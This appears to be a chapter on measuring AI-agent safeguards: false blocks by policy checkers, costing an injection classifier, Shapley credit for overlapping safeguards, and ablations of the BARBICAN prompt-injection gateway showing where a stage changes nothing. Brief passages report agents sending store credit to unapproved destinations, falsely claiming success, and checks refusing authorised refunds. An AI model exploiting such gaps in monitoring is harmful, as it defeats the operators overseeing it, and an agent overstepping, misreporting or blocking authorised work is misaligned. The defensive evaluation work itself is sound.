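Tool-Guard made the agents better at legitimate work. Without it, three of the six models used a forbidden tool in 4% to 7% of harmless tasks, for example by sending store credit to an unapproved destination in response to a valid refund request. All 32 of Tool-Guard's interruptions involved those three models. With it, no model broke policy in a harmless task, and average completion rose by almost three points. An evaluator who counted the 32 interruptions as false positives would have recorded this improvement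 as harm to legitimate work.

Some of Policy-Guard's 307 interruptions stopped a call that broke policy. Others stopped a call that the agent made before the customer had explicitly confirmed it, and the same call passed once the customer had done so. But in 101 episodes, Policy-Guard blocked an authorised call and never let it through, and 100 of those tasks failed. In one failed task, the back office had already approved a refund, and the approval was on the customer's profile. The agent read the details back to the customer and got a clear yes. Policy-Guard still blocked the refund three times because it required separate proof that someone had completed the review. The agent gave up and passed the customer to a human.

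The benchmark counts that handover as a failure, though a real retailer might count it as a delay because a person could still issue the refund.

The recovery rates in the last row are hard to interpret because they combine harmless tasks with attacks. Of Policy-Guard's 512 blocked episodes, 307 were harmless and 205 were attacks. Even if all 205 attack episodes ended correctly, at least 126 of the harmless ones (41%) must have too. Since 100 harmless tasks failed after a false block, probably no more than 207 (67%) recovered. The recovery rate for harmless tasks alone could therefore be well below the combined rate of 64.6%.

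Simple confidence intervals would also be too narrow, because the episodes are not independent. The 207 tasks consist of nine versions of each of 23 originals, and every model attempted the same tasks. Treating all 1,242 episodes as independent would give an interval of about 22% to 27% around the 24.7% figure. Tool-Guard's record of no lasting false blocks also comes from only 23 kinds of request, and its rules may not cover others.

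Fewer interruptions don't always mean proportionally fewer failures. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent, removing Policy-Guard's checklist cut the number of harmless episodes Policy-Guard interrupted from 32 to 10. The number in which an authorised call never got through fell less sharply, from 17 to nine, and all ten tasks that were still interrupted failed. In most of the interruptions that disappeared, the authorised call had eventually gone through anyway.

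### Sorting stopped calls by cause

After measuring how much work a safeguard obstructs, an operator needs to find out why. Sankar and colleagues recorded why their formally verified check, LeanGuard, stopped each call. In 2,780 episodes of simulated customer service, it stopped 1,702 calls. The most common reasons were missing authority or consent (572 calls), calls that were malformed or used a tool outside the agent's permissions (551), and steps taken in the wrong order (411). LeanGuard could stop a call for more than one reason.

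Of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped, it stopped 236 (14%) for reasons that do not appear in the benchmark's written policy. A fault in how the surrounding software handled prices caused 72 of these blocks. The other 164 calls broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the policy. Finding these 236 blocks did not require guessing what the calls would have done. An operator with a written policy can find such blocks in the same way, by checking each block against the policy.

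The researchers also sorted the 1,613 denials that came from policy rules by what the agent would have had to do differently:

| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use one of its own tools instead of the customer's | 534 |
| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change an argument | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
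| Nothing, because policy ruled the action out | 153 |

About 79% of the denials left the agent a permitted way forward, so the effect on task completion depended on whether the agent found it. When LeanGuard only reported that a call had not run, agents completed 68.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without the check (p = 0.007, with 1,390 episodes in each condition). When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they completed 70.9%, which is not clearly different from the unguarded rate (p = 0.21). The average combines a loss of about eight points in the retail tasks with gains of about two and a half in the airline and telecom tasks.

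The hints raised the recovery rate from 5.5% (34 of 620 denied actions) to 9.1% (48 of 526). These rates can't be compared directly with the 65% and 92% from Hashemi Rad and colleagues because they measure something different. Sankar and colleagues count a recovery only if the agent meets the missing requirement and then carries out the denied action. They don't count cases where the agent drops the forbidden action and finishes the task another way.

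On a second benchmark, DTap, the researchers deliberately gave agents permission to read records but not to change them. Completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, though it stayed at 75% in telecom, where harmless tasks rarely need to change a record. For each of the 1,918 harmless cases that the agent solved only without LeanGuard, the researchers looked up LeanGuard's first intervention. In 992 cases, it had refused to register a patient, which made most later steps in those medical tasks impossible. In another 810, the agent needed to make a change it had no permission to make. Only 103 cases began with LeanGuard stopping a call because it lacked information or couldn't determine the call's effect. In the last 13, LeanGuard never intervened, so the two runs differed by chance. An operator with this breakdown would start by changing the permissions and leave the checking software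 alone.

### The break-even point

The retailer can now put a price on its injection classifier, which stopped 40 injections and raised 460 false alarms. Suppose each false alarm falls in a different task and 65% of those tasks recover, roughly the rate for Policy-Guard. Then 299 tasks finish late and 161 fail, or about four lost tasks for every injection stopped. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much worse an injection is than a lost task. The classifier is worth using if:

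T × s × H > F × [(1 − q) × L + q × D]

Here T is the number of injections stopped and s is the share of them that would have succeeded. H is the harm done by a successful injection, F is the number of false alarms, and q is the share of interrupted tasks that recover. L is the harm done by losing a task and D is the harm done by a delay.

If a lost task costs the retailer $20 and a delay costs $2, the false alarms cost $3,818. If all 40 injections would have succeeded, the classifier pays for itself once a successful injection does more than about $95 of damage on average. If only one in four would have succeeded, that threshold rises to about $382. At a recovery rate of 41%, the lowest consistent with the Policy-Guard data, the $95 threshold rises to $145.

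Counting blocked instructions can overstate how many hazards a safeguard prevented, because some unsafe instructions would have failed anyway. In a household simulator with GPT-4o as the planner and no guardrail, Wang and colleagues found that unsafe instructions led to the intended hazard in only 48% of episodes on average. A safeguard that blocked all of these instructions would have prevented about one hazard for every two blocks.

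The same reasoning applies to individual rules within a safeguard. With lookups exempt, Shavit's ordering rules cut the share of attacked runs in which the attack succeeded from 4.3% to 2.0%, but raised the share of harmless tasks blocked from 8.8% to 23.2%. Suppose one task in 1,000 is under attack and every blocked task is lost. The ordering rules would then be worth keeping only if a successful attack did more than about 6,000 times as much harm as losing a task.

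Some harms are large enough to justify many false alarms, especially harms that nobody can undo. An operator can redo a lost task, but can't recover money that has left the country or deleted records that have no backup. If a wrong deletion would cost $1 million and a lost task costs $20, a safeguard breaks even when just one alarm in about 50,000 is real, even if every interrupted task is lost. Averages also understate the case for caution when a single loss could close the business, because that loss may come before the savings from fewer interruptions add up.

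This argument assumes that people keep the safeguard switched on and read its alarms, which they probably won't do when only one alarm in 50,000 is real. False blocks can also be irreversible, such as when a refused payment misses a legal deadline. An operator can limit both problems by applying the strictest checks only to actions it can't undo, and by holding doubtful actions for review instead of refusing them. If the retailer held each flagged message until a person had read it, all 460 false alarms would end as delays and would cost $920 instead of $3,818, plus the time spent reading the 500 messages.

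## Switching safeguards off or fixing their verdicts

Whether the retailer's injection classifier was worth its false alarms depended on how many of the 40 injections it intercepted would have succeeded without it. An ablation can estimate that number by running the same tasks with and without the classifier. Switching a component off like this is called deletion, and it is the simplest kind of ablation. It works well for a safeguard that acts alone. When an agent has several safeguards, the result also depends on which others are running and on what happens to the inputs the missing one would have judged.

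### Two safeguards that cover for each other

Suppose the retailer builds a copy of its service with test accounts and runs the same tasks, some containing planted injections, in four configurations. An incident is a wrong change to a customer's record.

| Injection classifier | Approval prompt | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 60 |
| On | Off | 20 |
| Off | On | 20 |
| On | On | 15 |

Deleting only the classifier from the full system raises incidents from 15 to 20, and deleting only the approval prompt does the same. Deleting both raises incidents to 60, so together they prevent 45. Someone who saw only the results of the single deletions might decide that neither safeguard does much and remove both.

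The figures are easy to explain if each safeguard always stops the same incidents. Of the 60 incidents, either safeguard can stop 35, only the classifier can stop another 5, only the approval prompt can stop a different 5, and neither can stop the remaining 15. Deleting one safeguard understates its contribution, because it reveals only the 5 incidents that the other can't stop. Adding one to an unprotected agent overstates its contribution, because whichever safeguard is added first is credited with all 35 shared incidents and appears to prevent 40.

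The Shapley value is a compromise between these two measurements. Lloyd Shapley, an economist, proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains from cooperation. It averages a safeguard's effect over every order in which an operator could add the safeguards. The classifier prevents 40 incidents if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its value is 22.5, and so is the approval prompt's. Each gets its own 5 incidents plus half of the 35 they share. For n safeguards, the value of safeguard i is:

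φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of safeguards other than i, and v(S) is the number of incidents prevented when only the safeguards in S are on. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the safeguards in S come before i.

Shapley values always add up to the total, here 45. Two safeguards that have the same effect in every combination get the same value, and one that never changes the result gets zero. These properties make Shapley values a reasonable way to divide credit, but they don't predict the effect of removing a safeguard; for example, no change to the retailer's system alters incidents by 22.5.

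Suppose instead that the approvers could spot a bad change only when the classifier had flagged it, and that the classifier's flags did nothing without an approver. There would be 60 incidents with neither safeguard, 60 with either alone and 15 with both. Each safeguard's Shapley value would again be 22.5, but removing either one would now add 45 incidents instead of 5.

The value also depends on which safeguards are in the comparison. If the retailer in the first example installed an exact copy of the classifier, the approval prompt's value would fall from 22.5 to 16.7, even though the prompt would stop the same incidents as before. The number of configurations also doubles with each added safeguard, from 16 with four safeguards to 1,024 with ten, so analysts with many safeguards usually estimate the value from a random sample of the orders in which safeguards can be added.

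The four original counts are more useful than any summary of them for deciding whether to remove a safeguard. They also show how uncertain the small effects are. If incidents occur independently, the difference between 15 and 20 could easily arise by chance, but the difference between 15 and 60 could not.

A deployed system showed this kind of overlap. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) tested a business application with a layer of checks between the model and the application's own code. The agent completed 23 of 25 trials with no unsafe changes when the layer was in place, and 17 when some of the layer's checks were disabled. The application's own permission checks still caught most of the violations, but two wrong changes got through because the agent had picked the wrong record in a valid request from an authorised user. Judged only by the number of escaped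 violations, the layer would therefore appear to contribute very little, though much of what it stops would be dangerous in an application with weaker checks.

According to Sohail and Haider, the unprotected system had a lower completion rate because it retried after generic errors or falsely claimed success, while the layer's specific error messages helped the model correct its requests. The gap of six in 25 trials could still be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07, treating the two conditions as separate samples).

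### What "off" means

The retailer's approval prompt held 8,000 write calls, and approvers allowed 7,760 and refused 240. If the retailer deletes the prompt, 240 decisions change when the harness lets every held call through, and 7,760 change when it refuses any call without an approval. Both results are accurate, so an ablation result can't be interpreted unless the report says what happened to the held calls.

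Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, examined evaluations of 19 layered defences against prompt injection. Sixteen measured the contribution of components by removing or isolating them, but only one stated clearly what happened to the removed component's inputs. Their survey was not a systematic review.

The two researchers then ran their own experiments on BARBICAN, a gateway built by their research group that screens text passing between an agent and its tools. Its documentation describes four tiers:

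1. Pattern rules look for known signs of an attack.
2. A semantic layer compares each input with known categories of attack and gives it a score.
3. A calibrator sets one threshold for blocking and a lower one for review.
4. An arbitrator, which is a small neural classifier, judges the inputs that score between the two thresholds.

The gateway fails closed, so it blocks any input that remains unresolved. The test set contained 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious. Before changing anything, the researchers re-ran the gateway's recorded evaluation, which had an accuracy of 88.26%, and reproduced the result for every prompt. In that run, 7,453 prompts reached the arbitrator, and 96.82% of them were attacks.

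They changed the arbitrator in four ways:

- **Deletion** switches it off.
- **Substitution** keeps it in place but replaces every verdict with the same constant, "malicious" or "benign". The rules that route inputs to the arbitrator and act on its verdicts stay the same.
- **Repair** corrects a fault in it.
- **Transplant** replaces it with a different classifier.

| Change | Decisions changed |
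|---|---|
| Deletion, passing its inputs on as allowed | 674 |
| Deletion, leaving its inputs under review with no verdict | 135 |
| Deletion, using the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Substitution, always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution, always "benign" | 140 |
| Repair | 55 |
| Transplant of a stronger classifier | 16 |

The deletion results differ by a factor of 56. In the first version, the gateway's policy stage allowed the 7,453 inputs, so the rule for blocking unresolved inputs no longer applied to them. A later step blocked 6,767 of them again, and the other 686 went through. Of the 674 changed decisions, 673 were attacks that the gateway had previously stopped. A conventional ablation would credit the arbitrator with catching all 673, but most of that effect came from marking the inputs as allowed, not from how well the arbitrator classified them.

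In the second version, the inputs stayed under review, so the gateway blocked nearly all of them. In the third, the fallback treated a missing arbitrator as a "malicious" verdict, so this version matches the first substitution.

### The inputs a verdict can change

Substitution gives a firmer answer because it sets an upper limit on the effect of any verdict. The gateway blocks an input if a stage returns "malicious", and also if the stage returns "benign" but a release rule refuses the input. The stage's verdict could therefore affect only the inputs that reach it and that the release rule would allow, which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş call the admissible set.

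Suppose 100 inputs reach a stage, 90 of them attacks and 10 harmless. The release rule refuses anything that contains a link, which covers 70 of the attacks and 8 of the harmless inputs. The admissible set is the other 22 inputs, 20 attacks and 2 harmless. Three limits follow:

- Replacing the stage's verdicts with any others can change at most 22 decisions.
- Compared with always answering "malicious", the stage can gain at most 2 correct decisions, because it can gain only by releasing harmless inputs.
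- Compared with always answering "benign", it can gain at most 20, because it can gain only by blocking attacks that would otherwise go through.

A perfect classifier would therefore beat the better constant by 2 decisions out of 100. In general, however accurate its classifier is, a stage can beat the better constant by at most the number of harmless inputs or the number of attacks in the admissible set, whichever is smaller.

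The argument depends on three assumptions. The release rule may depend on whether the verdict is "malicious" or "benign", but not on the classifier's confidence. The stage must not affect inputs that never reach it. The system also must not carry information from one input to the next, as it would if it blocked a user after three suspicious messages.

In BARBICAN's normal run, the arbitrator's "benign" verdicts released 12 inputs. When its verdict was fixed at "benign", those 12 and another 140 were released. The admissible set, meaning the inputs that a "benign" verdict could release, therefore held 152 inputs, about 2% of those that reached the arbitrator. All 152 were attacks. About 237 harmless inputs also reached the arbitrator, but the release rule would have blocked all of them even with a "benign" verdict.

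Always answering "malicious" was therefore the best possible policy for this stage. It blocked the 12 attacks that the real arbitrator had released and made no new mistakes. The arbitrator had returned "malicious" for 6,111 of its 7,453 inputs, a fire rate of 82%, so a log of its firings would have made it look useful.

### Why a better classifier did slightly worse

The arbitrator had been running with a faulty setting in its tokenizer, the software that splits text into units for a model. The setting was meant for another type of model and inserted "unknown" markers between words, so a 29-unit input became 51 units. With this setting, the classifier ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt 39% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Correcting the setting raised this to 86%.

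The gateway's recall nevertheless fell from 80.67% to 80.34%, and its false positive rate did not change. The repaired classifier returned "benign" 2,747 times, up from 1,342. When nearly all the inputs are attacks, most "benign" verdicts are wrong even from a fairly good classifier, and here 93.3% were. Most of the wrong verdicts had no effect because the release rule refused the input, but 53 attacks got through, up from 12. The repair also produced more correct "benign" verdicts, but none of those could release anything.

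The researchers then put Prompt Guard 2, a public classifier, in the arbitrator's position. It correctly identified 202 harmless inputs, but the gateway blocked them all anyway, and only 16 decisions changed. When they put the classifier in the semantic layer instead, 1,015 decisions changed, recall rose to 81.31% and the false positive rate fell from 4.16% to 3.69%. The semantic layer has more influence because its scores determine which inputs the gateway blocks, allows or sends for review.

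A classifier's mistakes also matter more when it has more influence. With Prompt Guard 2 in both positions, recall fell to 75.94%. The new semantic scores met the conditions of a release rule that had never fired before, and the arbitrator's "benign" verdicts then allowed 735 inputs through. An admissible set therefore applies to only one configuration of the whole system, and an operator who changes an earlier stage has to measure it again.

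### When deletion and substitution agree

To test how general the result is, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş simulated a cascade from public classifiers. Prompt Guard 2 judged the clear cases and passed the rest to Llama Guard 3. About 48% of the inputs that reached Llama Guard 3 were attacks, and the admissible set contained 1,231 harmless inputs. Llama Guard 3 made 519 more correct decisions than the better constant verdict would have. Deletion and substitution gave results of similar size.

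The researchers then changed which inputs the first classifier passed on. When at least 97% of those inputs were attacks, even the best possible verdicts could have gained at most 80 correct decisions out of 3,000. One good classifier gained 31 to 52 with its threshold adjusted for these inputs. Without that adjustment, it lost several hundred, because a threshold chosen for ordinary traffic produces too many "benign" verdicts when almost every input is an attack.

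Deletion could overstate or understate a stage's influence, depending on how many inputs the release rule admitted. Deletion with everything allowed changed more than nine times as many decisions as substitution when the rule admitted only a tenth of the inputs, but between a quarter and two-thirds as many when it admitted all of them.

An independent design called SafeHarness has a more extreme version of BARBICAN's problem. It sends text to a language model only after a pattern rule matches, then sets a warning flag if either the rule matches or the model detects a problem. The rule has always matched by the time the model runs, so the model's verdict can't change the flag. The model also rewrites the text before the agent reads it, which may help, but the researchers did not test the rewriting.

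The evidence from BARBICAN is limited partly because the researchers built the system and chose which experiments to run, though they report every run and have released the records. Their generator wrote 82% of the prompts, and the gateway has hand-written rules that target patterns the generator produces. On 900 attacks from outside collections, BARBICAN's recall was only 31.2%. The arbitrator's inputs in that set were much more balanced, with about 44% attacks, but the transplanted classifier still changed nothing because the release rule refused every harmless input the classifier identified. The experiment also covered only the classification of single prompts, not agents working on tasks.

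### An automated test for verdicts that change nothing

The ToolGuardian design recommends mutation testing for rules. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş adapt the method to a safeguard's verdicts by replacing them with useless ones. If the benchmark results show no clear difference, either the real verdicts aren't improving the results or the benchmark is too weak to detect the improvement.

Their test is designed to run automatically whenever someone changes the system:

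1. Run the benchmark normally, then again with every verdict fixed at "benign". The stage's inputs that the second run releases form the admissible set.
2. Calculate the result of always answering "malicious" by marking all of the stage's inputs as blocked. This needs no extra run.
3. Check whether the real stage makes significantly more correct decisions than each constant.
4. If the admissible set contains at least 25 harmless inputs, replace the verdicts with random ones that say "malicious" equally often. Repeat this many times (100 in the researchers' runs) and check that nearly all the random versions do significantly worse than the real stage.
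5. Reject the change if the stage fails either check, unless the operator has declared the stage redundant.

The researchers planted four faults in 42 versions of the public cascade and compared the substitution test with two common checks. One compares the system's results with those of the last good version. The other monitors how well the classifier separates attacks from harmless inputs. The table shows in how many versions each check detected the fault.

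| Planted fault | Substitution test | Comparison with last good version | Monitoring the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's scores reversed | 31 | 31 | 36 |
| Scores mostly random | 29 | 32 | 36 |
| Release rule stops working | 42 | 20 | 0 |
| Classifier's threshold drifts | 8 | 15 | 0 |

When the release rule stops working, the classifier stays as accurate as before, so monitoring it doesn't reveal the fault. The system's overall results may also barely change if few harmless inputs reach the classifier. The substitution test detects the fault because the admissible set becomes empty. The test is worse at detecting faults in the classifier itself, and it can miss a damaged stage that still beats both constants.

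The researchers report no false alarms, but they count one only when the test flags a healthy stage that beats both constants. All 17 such stages passed. The test flagged the other 25 healthy stages because they did not clearly beat a constant. Those warnings may be correct, but an operator would have to investigate each one or declare the stage redundant. The researchers counted a fault as detected only if it raised a flag that the healthy version had not.

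BARBICAN's history shows why the test needs to run after every change. In earlier versions, the gateway's memory of known attacks contained entries from the test set, and the arbitrator's admissible set held 3,309 harmless inputs. Cleaning the memory cut the false positive rate from 64.5% to 4.2%, but it also left no harmless inputs in the admissible set, although nobody had changed the arbitrator. The effect of the tokenizer fault was visible in the gateway's results before the cleaning but not afterwards.

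A stage that fails the test may still be worth keeping as a backup in case another safeguard breaks. But if the operator wants the stage to let through harmless inputs that would otherwise be blocked, a better classifier won't help until the release rule changes.

### Ablations with an agent in the loop

BARBICAN judges each prompt once, so the researchers could compare its decisions one by one. An agent reacts to what its harness does, and two runs of the same task can take different paths. Ablations of whole harnesses therefore compare completed tasks or scores, and chance accounts for more of the difference. Most of the components in the next three studies help the agent finish its work, and only some also act as safeguards.

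In *Co-Sight Harness*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed parts of a harness that the telecoms company ZTE uses to turn requirements into designs, a process of more than 200 steps. In *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution Cycles*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) did the same for an agent that does household tasks in two simulators, BEHAVIOR and ProcTHOR. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published rates and the number of tasks.

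| Harness and component removed | Fall in tasks completed, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Sight: acceptance checks and rework | 22.5 | 12 to 33 |
| Co-Sight: saved state and recovery | 17.5 | 8 to 27 |
| Co-Sight: separate evaluator | 4.2 | −5 to 13 |
| Co-Sight: retrieval of documents | 4.2 | −5 to 13 |
| Household agent, BEHAVIOR: limits on repetition | 17.6 | 11 to 24 |
| Household agent, BEHAVIOR: checking and recovery | 13.3 | 7 to 20 |
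| Household agent, BEHAVIOR: memory | 5.5 | −1 to 12 |
| Household agent, ProcTHOR: limits on repetition | 11.8 | 6 to 17 |
| Household agent, ProcTHOR: checking and recovery | 1.8 | −4 to 8 |
| Household agent, ProcTHOR: memory | 1.3 | −5 to 7 |

Five of the ten effects are clearly larger than chance would explain. The intervals treat the two conditions in each pair as separate samples, although both used the same tasks. A task-by-task comparison would probably give narrower intervals, but the papers do not provide the results for each task.

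For Co-Sight, the researchers ran 120 cases 13 times in each configuration. Their published confidence intervals are those for 120 trials, and every completion rate equals a whole number of cases out of 120. They report averages over the 13 runs, but their published figures don't show how much the runs differed.

In many harness ablations, removing checks and retries reduces computing time as well as protection. The Co-Sight study also accounted for this by testing a version that replaced these components with a longer prompt and more retries, using the same number of tokens as the full system. That version completed 61.7% of cases, against 88.3% for the full system, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

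In a separate Co-Sight experiment, the researchers added components to a basic agent. The agent alone completed 50% of cases. It completed 75% with the controls (checks, saved state and a fixed sequence of stages), 60% with better retrieval, and 90% with both. The Shapley values are 27.5 points for the controls and 12.5 for retrieval. Each component's effect changes by only five points depending on which is added first, so the two hardly overlap, and removing one at a time gives a fair guide to their contributions.

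A small overall effect can hide a large effect on one type of task. Removing document retrieval from Co-Sight barely changed completion, but recall of the required content fell from 0.88 to 0.55. Removing checking and recovery from the household agent cut its success on BEHAVIOR's failure-recovery tasks from 65.4% to 21.5%, while its success on routine tasks rose by an insignificant two points. Failure-recovery tasks made up 31% of that benchmark. If they made up 5% of a real deployment's work, checking and recovery would raise overall success by only about two points.

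Limits on repetition stop the household agent from searching or re-checking indefinitely. On ProcTHOR, the model completed 21.1% of tasks with no special harness, 32.2% with the full harness, and 20.4% with everything except these limits. Removing the limits eliminated the harness's entire benefit, but part of this effect may come from interactions between components. Wei and colleagues observed that the memory and checking components can themselves lead the agent to keep looking instead of acting, so the limits may be partly containing a problem that other parts of the harness made worse. Testing the limits without memory or checking would help show how much they contribute on their own, but the published ablation removes only one component at a time.

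### Counting the error a component should prevent

An overall score also can't show whether a component helps for the reason its designers intended. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) addressed this by choosing a target error for each component before the ablation. Their agent worked on 241 simulated science tasks with three aids: cards of relevant knowledge, checks on proposed actions, and a memory of earlier observations.

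| Component removed | Target error | Tasks with the error, full harness | Tasks with the error, component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge cards | Wrong fact or answer | 4 | 28 |
| Action checks | Committing to an object when the rules forbid it | 0 | 30 |
| Memory | Repeating observations with known results | 14 | 48 |

The zero for action checks was almost guaranteed, because the researchers counted the same actions that the checks block. Without the checks, the agent took a forbidden action in 30 tasks, which is a more informative result. Removing the checks also caused 16 new failures with the worst possible score, and 12 of those happened at the forbidden action. This links the checks to the harm much more closely than a lower average score would. The link was weaker for memory, because some of the new failures after its removal did not involve repeated observations.

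The researchers ran each reduced harness only once, but removing one component lowered the average score by 14.3 to 20.2 points, depending on the component, which is too much for ordinary noise to explain. Three runs of the full harness had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the most variable harness tested with this model on these tasks had one of 2.0. The half-point gap between the two smallest effects is too small to rank those components.

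This study is also one of the few to test every combination. The drops from removing each of the three components alone add up to 49.3 points, and removing all three together caused a drop of 47.5. These components therefore did largely separate jobs, unlike the retailer's two safeguards.

### Switching safeguards in live service

A test environment can't reproduce every customer or attacker, so an operator may want to run an ablation on live traffic. The most reliable method is to switch a safeguard on or off at random and compare outcomes. If the retailer randomises two safeguards independently, it can fill all four rows of the incident table in one experiment and measure how much the safeguards overlap.

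If the retailer randomised individual write calls, approvers would see half as many prompts and might read each one more carefully, in which case the experiment would overstate how well they perform under the normal load. Randomising whole teams of approvers avoids this, because a team that keeps the prompt also keeps its full workload. Tasks from one customer should also stay in the same group, since an early mistake can affect later requests.

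Staged switching suits safeguards that an operator can't change task by task. A retailer with eight regional teams might introduce a new check to one more team each week, in random order. Each week, it can compare the teams that have the check with those still waiting for it. A new model released that week would affect both groups, whereas it could distort an interrupted time series from a single team.

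These experiments cause some of the harm they measure. Suppose 1% of tasks lead to an incident without a safeguard and 0.5% with it. The retailer would need about 4,700 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and the unprotected group would have about 23 incidents that the safeguard would have prevented. This number of additional incidents is roughly the same for any rare harm that a safeguard halves. If incidents were ten times rarer, for example, each group would need about 47,000 tasks, and there would still be about 23 additional incidents.

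That may be acceptable when each incident delays a parcel, but clearly not when each one deletes $1 million of records or puts someone in danger. Switching a safeguard off is easier to justify when the operator doesn't know whether it helps overall, any harm would be small and reversible, and another protection remains in place. The operator should decide in advance how many incidents will end the experiment. Customers who bear the risk have a claim to be told about it, especially if they gain nothing from the result.

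Randomising the introduction of a new safeguard is usually easier to justify than randomising the removal of an old one, because nobody loses protection they already had. A gradual launch also leaves some customers waiting anyway. If early results show a large benefit, the operator can stop randomising and give the safeguard to everyone.

When switching a safeguard off would be too dangerous, the main substitute is to keep it enforcing and run only the alternative in shadow mode. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a cheaper detector could replace its injection classifier. It runs the new detector on the same 50,000 tool results, and the detector flags 36 of the 40 injections the classifier caught and 3 of the 10 the classifier missed. Replacing the classifier would lose 4 detections and gain 3, while using both would catch 43 injections.

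The 10 missed injections are also useful because the agent did read them. If it ignored 8 of them, that is some evidence that many of the 40 intercepted injections would have failed too. The evidence is weak, since there are only 10 cases and injections that evade a classifier may differ from those it catches.

An operator can also look for verdicts that change nothing while leaving every safeguard on. Whenever a safeguard returns a verdict, the harness can calculate what it would have enforced under the opposite verdict and log the result without acting on it. If the opposite verdict would never have changed the enforced action, the safeguard has no effect in its current position, however often it fires. Where the action would have changed, the log still can't show what the agent would have done next.

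## Scoring the steps of a trajectory

In the ablations of whole harnesses, every effect clearly distinguishable from chance was larger than ten points. Many safeguards matter in far fewer than 10% of tasks. Step-level evaluation judges each step of a trajectory as well as its outcome, so it can find the tasks in which a safeguard had something to catch.

### What an outcome score hides

Suppose each of the 20 steps in one of the retailer's tasks succeeds 98% of the time, and a single failed step ruins the task. Then 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of tasks succeed. A check that repairs half of the step errors cuts the error rate from 2% to 1% and raises success to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. With e for the error rate per step, r for the share of errors repaired and n for the number of steps:

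task success = [1 − e × (1 − r)]ⁿ

Very different systems can have the same outcome score. An agent that makes an error on 4% of its steps, in a harness that repairs half of those errors, also completes 67% of tasks. Without the repairs it would complete only 44%, but the outcome score doesn't show that the agent depends on its harness.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky and that an unrepaired error always makes the task fail. Real agents often correct their own mistakes, and some do so much more than others. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored trajectories from 15 model services on simulated banking tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 had almost equal scores for planning (84.1 and 84.3 out of 100), but their scores for recovering from an earlier error were 37.9 and 69.4. The recovery scores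 are only roughly probabilities, but if we treat them that way and assume a 2% error rate per step, GPT-5.5 would complete 78% of 20-step tasks and Claude Opus 5 would complete 88%.

Errors also cluster. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, point out that an early mistake can propagate into later decisions, and some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.5% in nine tasks out of ten and 15.5% in the tenth. The average is still 2%, but 82% of tasks succeed instead of 67%, because the errors are concentrated in tasks that would have failed anyway. Clustering alone therefore raises the success rate as much as the check did, so an operator can't infer the step error rate from the task success rate.

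Rare effects almost disappear in an outcome score. A safeguard that changes the result in 1% of tasks moves the score by at most one point, and by less if some of the changes are for the worse. The number of tasks needed in each group to detect a change from p₁ to p₂ is about:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For success rates of 67% and 66%, n is about 35,000. The retailer has only 10,000 tasks in total. If it split them into two groups of 5,000, the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 2.6 points.

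Most of the noise comes from the one-third of tasks that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the retailer instead counts the specific error that the safeguard should stop, which occurs in 1% of tasks without the safeguard and never with it. About 800 tasks per group would then be enough. An analyst can also use the step records to find and read the 100 or so trajectories in which the error occurred or the safeguard fired.

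### Matching steps to a reference path

The simplest way to score steps is to write down a correct sequence of actions and measure how far the agent departs from it. Suppose the reference for a refund is to find the order, check the policy, issue the refund and add a note. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, so an agent that looks up the customer first and then follows the reference has an edit distance of 1. Dividing that by the longer sequence's five steps and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 80%. An agent that takes the four reference steps but refunds the wrong customer has a similarity of 100%.

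Bouchard and Chauhan use a measure of this kind to compare repeated runs of the same task. They acknowledge that comparing types of action ignores the actions' arguments and may penalise valid alternatives. Strict matching would also mark down harmless variations such as doing two lookups in the opposite order or using one tool in place of two.

A reference is more useful as a source of correct answers than as a route the agent must follow. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) provides validated plans for 101 tasks that use live online services, averaging 5.4 tool calls each. Because the services' data changes from day to day, one agent follows the plan while the agent under test works on the same task. A model then compares their results and marks the answer and the trajectory separately, each from 1 to 5. The tested agent can take a different route and still get full marks for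 the answer. Revising the plans took about 120 hours of expert work, and a plan needs revising again whenever a tool it uses changes.

### Checking steps against rules

A program can score each step of a run by checking it against rules that state which tools, records and recipients are permitted. The rules don't have to prescribe the whole route. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this approach in HarnessAudit, a benchmark of 210 tasks in eight areas such as finance, healthcare and software engineering. Every task is a harmless request, but the agent is able to access forbidden tools and other people's records. The rules stay hidden until the run is over, so an agent can't tailor its behaviour to them.

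HarnessAudit has three layers. The first, boundary compliance, covers unauthorised tool use, access to protected resources, and information sent to the wrong recipient. The second, execution fidelity, covers whether the agent reached the task's checkpoints through valid actions. To test the third, stability, the researchers disturbed 105 of the tasks in five ways each, giving 525 cases: 210 with an injected instruction, 210 with an ambiguous goal, and 105 with a tool error.

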